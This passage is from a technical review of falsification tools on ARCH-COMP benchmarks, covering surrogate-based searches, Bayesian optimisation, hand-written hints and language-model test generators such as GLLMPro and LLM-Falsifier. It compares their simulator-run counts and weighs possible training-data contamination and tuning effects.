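On AT52, ARIsTEO needed 8.5 real runs, compared with 74.1 for random sampling. On AT6b, it succeeded in only four trials, which took 981.8 runs on average. Counting the unsuccessful trials, it needed about 3,200 runs per failure found, seven times as many as random sampling. A linear formula can't represent a gearbox that switches between gears, so the search probably kept finding inputs that caused a failure only on the surrogate, and checking each one took a real run.

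In Menghi and colleagues' own tests on five public models, ARIsTEO found 24% more violations than S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool that searches the real model directly, and took 31% less time. The satellite simulation should suit ARIsTEO better because each run takes 84 minutes. ARIsTEO found violations of three of its requirements, taking four hours on average for each, while S-TaLiRo found none in four hours. But four hours allows only about three runs of the satellite model, so almost any direct search would have failed. The result shows how useful a surrogate can be for slow simulators, but it is weak evidence about S-TaLiRo itself.

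### FReaK: the leader of 2025

FReaK also imitates the system, but with a richer surrogate. It adds quantities to the system's state so that the dynamics become approximately linear. For example, suppose x shrinks by 10% per step and the next value of y is 0.8y + x², which isn't linear. If the surrogate also tracks z = x², then z shrinks by 19% per step and the next y is 0.8y + z, so all three rules are linear. FReaK uses up to 20 such quantities and fits the weights to data from earlier runs.

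Because the surrogate's rules are linear, FReaK can calculate all the states the surrogate can reach. An optimisation solver then finds the reachable path with the lowest robustness, and FReaK tries that path's input on the real system (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). If the system passes, FReaK refits the surrogate and tries again. It exploits its current surrogate fully at every step and learns something new whenever the surrogate is wrong.

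FReaK had the best results of any tool on 20 of 21 free-format requirements in 2025. The exception was CC5, a nested requirement about gaps between cars, where random sampling had a lower mean than every tool.

FReaK did not take part in 2026, but the benchmark models stayed the same, so its fixed-format results are comparable with CRLFal's. FReaK needed fewer runs on 12 of CRLFal's 16 requirements, including AT1, where it needed 4.5 runs and CRLFal needed 30.7. CRLFal did better on some of the car requirements. On CCx, FReaK succeeded in seven trials with a mean of 1,723.6 runs, above the competition's limit of 1,500. The limit evidently did not apply to every entry.

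FReaK needs fewer simulator runs but more computation. Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*, identify the solver as the bottleneck, because its work can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. A requirement with many alternatives needs many such variables, and 20 of them allow about a million combinations. FReaK therefore makes most sense when one simulation takes longer than the solver.

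### ConBO-LS and Part-X: modelling the score

ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimisation that searches for failures of all of a model's requirements together, dropping each requirement once it finds a failure. The requirements share 1,500 runs, so the ten transmission requirements had an average of 150 runs each, while most other tools had 1,500 for each.

It samples 100 points before it starts to optimise. Its mean of 10.1 runs on AT51 was the lowest of any tool in 2026, but the optimiser chose none of those tests.

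The published means for ConBO-LS also appear to follow a different rule. On CC4 it succeeded in only one trial, so its mean and median over successful trials should be equal. The table instead gives a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500, which fit one success after 373 runs and nine failed trials counted as 1,500 runs each. If so, its mean of 1,131.7 on AT1, where it succeeded five times, would be about 763 by the competition's rule. This difference would make ConBO-LS look worse than it should next to tools whose means exclude failed trials.

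Part-X, from the same toolbox as ConBO-LS, divides the input space into regions and fits a separate model to each. It falsified AT1 in all ten trials with a mean of 30.5 runs, nearly identical to CRLFal's mean. Falsifying AT1 therefore did not require reinforcement learning, although random sampling never did so.

Part-X also estimates what share of all inputs breaks a requirement, with 95% confidence limits. These estimates would be useful when a search finds no failures. For AT1, the upper limit is 0.056%, which is consistent with random sampling finding no failures. Other estimates can't be right. For AT52, the upper limit is zero, but random sampling breaks the requirement about once in 74 runs. For AFC27, a fuel-controller requirement, Part-X estimates that at least 59% of inputs cause a failure, yet random sampling found none in ten trials, and the organisers' check did not confirm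 the failures Part-X reported. I would not rely on these limits for a safety argument until someone explains the discrepancies.

### ATheNA: hints written by hand

ATheNA's developers study each model and write down what a dangerous input might look like. The tool turns this description into a score, takes a weighted average of the score and the ordinary robustness, and minimises that average by simulated annealing.

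ATheNA's hint for AT1 is to keep the throttle high and the brake low. The hint is correct, and a single run at full throttle without braking would have falsified AT1, but ATheNA still failed in all ten trials. The hint changes each test's score, but the search must still raise every throttle value and lower every brake value by random steps, and full throttle exceeds the limit only narrowly.

The hints helped more on a pacemaker model, where ATheNA succeeded in all ten trials with a mean of 129.7 runs, while random sampling succeeded in six with a mean of 575.8. Neither mean includes the work of studying the model.

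### Language models that propose the next test

A language model can use the same kind of knowledge to write the input itself. GLLMPro gives GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of earlier tests. The model returns up to eight new inputs at a time. GLLMPro discards any that are invalid or that it has already run, simulates the rest and adds the results to the next prompt. For each proposal, the model also names the earlier test it built on, if any, so the developers can check afterwards whether it was exploring or refining.

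LLM-Falsifier, the language-model adversary that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published in September 2026, prompts its language model for one input at a time. The prompt covers the last ten runs and includes, for each run, some of the system's outputs over time and when robustness was lowest. For example, after a run in which the car reached 119.6 at second 20, the language model receives that speed and time along with the score of 0.4.

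Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared it with the 2025 results on 21 free-format requirements. It came first on 14, including two ties, although they stopped each trial after 100 runs to limit language-model fees. Some of the wins were narrow, such as 4.8 runs against FReaK's 5.9 on AT6c.

On six requirements, LLM-Falsifier found a failure on its first run in every trial. Three of these are easy, as random sampling finds a failure in 8 to 15 runs on average. A fourth, AT1, is hard for random sampling. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list random sampling as never finding a failure on the remaining two, but according to the 2025 report by Khandait and colleagues, nobody ran it on them.

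A numerical optimiser can't do this reliably, because it has no information before its first run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues examined the reasoning of a smaller open model on AT1. The model concluded that it needed high throttle and low brake, and its first input had full throttle and no braking throughout. CRLFal needed about 30 runs to reach a failure because it had to find out by experiment what the pedals do, a part of the exploration that a language model can skip.

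### What the names and the feedback contribute

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also ran GPT-5 nano, a small model, with less information in the prompt. The simplest prompt contained only numbered inputs, their ranges and the robustness scores. The next added the requirement and the signal names, and the full prompt also included the outputs and the critical moment. The table shows the mean number of runs, with the number of successful trials in brackets where it was below ten.

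| Requirement | Numbers only | With names and requirement | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AT6a: like AT6b, with a speed limit of 35 for four seconds | 42.6 (7) | 33.9 (9) | 9.7 |
| CC5 | 12.0 | 59.0 (5) | 29.0 (7) |
| NNx: a magnet follows a prescribed path | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On AT1, the names account for nearly all of the gain. AT6a requires the car to go fast early on while its engine stays slow, so the right throttle is in the middle, and the language model has to find it from feedback. On NNx, the first guess worked every time even without names, so succeeding on the first run doesn't show that the language model understands magnets. It may just tend to produce regular inputs, such as the same value throughout.

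On CC5, the names made the search worse. GLLMPro also did poorly, succeeding in seven trials with a mean of 250.9 runs, while random sampling succeeded in every trial with a mean of 37.4. Both language models probably produced a plausible but wrong strategy for breaking this complicated requirement and kept refining it. If so, prior knowledge can have the same effect as exploiting too early.

LLM-Falsifier's worst result relative to random sampling was on NN, which requires a magnet to settle near its target soon after the target moves. It succeeded in one trial out of ten, on the 97th run, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, with a mean of 38.6 runs. At that rate, random sampling would succeed within 100 runs about 93% of the time, so the limit of 100 runs per trial doesn't explain the difference. Random sampling would have found about 26 failures in the 997 runs LLM-Falsifier used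 to find one. The signal names don't indicate which movements the controller handles badly.

Alternating the language model's proposals with random inputs would be a sensible precaution. Falsifying AT1 would still take one run if the language model went first, and falsifying NN would take at most about 77 on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest a different combination, in which a language model explores and a numerical optimiser refines what it finds.

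The input format matters for language models as well. LLM-Falsifier, using the free format's smooth signals, never broke AT51, the first-gear requirement. It broke AT54, the fourth-gear requirement, in only one trial, with a small open model. GLLMPro broke both in every trial with the fixed format's sudden changes, though it needed more runs than random sampling. The uninformative robustness score therefore only partly explains LLM-Falsifier's poor results on these two requirements.

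### Did the language models already know the answers?

The benchmarks are public, and the transmission requirements are more than ten years old. Khandait, Formica and colleagues (2024) published the 2024 competition results in October of that year, ten months before the version of GPT-5 that GLLMPro uses was released. Text about the benchmarks could easily have been in GPT-5's training data.

The experiment with the names can't distinguish reasoning about the car from recognising a familiar benchmark, because removing the words "throttle" and "brake" makes both harder.

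LLM-Falsifier failed on AT51 every time, even though the 2025 report gives ATheNA's hint for it, with exact throttle values of 35%, 0% and 50% and hard braking. This is weak evidence against simple recall, since the hint may have been published too late to be in the training data. AT1 also requires no recall, because anyone who knows what a throttle does would try the right input first.

A better test would use new models whose signals have no physical meaning. The competition has had five of these since 2025, all generated by a program. GLLMPro has no results on them, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues didn't include them either. I suspect both tools would lose most of their advantage there, with or without contamination, because they could no longer get useful information from the signal names.

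### No winner

Khandait and colleagues conclude that no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others, and name no winner. The fixed-format results support this. The table again gives the mean number of runs, with the number of successful trials in brackets if it was below ten. The FReaK figures are from 2025.

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | FReaK | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
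| AT1 | none | 30.7 | none | none | 4.5 | 1 |
| AT53 | 1.5 | 13 | 1.7 | 13.1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| AT6b | 472.2 | 53.3 | 981.8 (4) | 293.6 (9) | 17.4 | 316.7 (9) |
| CC5 | 37.4 | 4.5 | 33.4 | 91.9 | 47.5 | 250.9 (7) |
| NN | 277.2 | not entered | 129.2 | 52.9 | 37.2 | 158.2 |

Tuning makes the comparison less fair than it seems from the shared rules. FlexiFal uses a decision tree as its surrogate, and its developers chose the size of the initial data set by trial and error, aiming for the smallest one that led to a failure. The simulator runs used for this tuning don't count in the competition. A tester with a new system would have to do such runs, whereas random sampling needs no tuning once the input format is set.

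Means over ten trials also vary a lot by chance. ATheNA and ARIsTEO each used the same settings in 2025 and 2026, but ATheNA's mean on AT51 fell from 230.8 runs to 85.9, and ARIsTEO's mean on CC5 doubled from 16.7 to 33.4. A twofold difference between two tools on one requirement is therefore weak evidence that either is better. CRLFal's ninefold lead over random sampling on AT6b is much too large for chance to explain.
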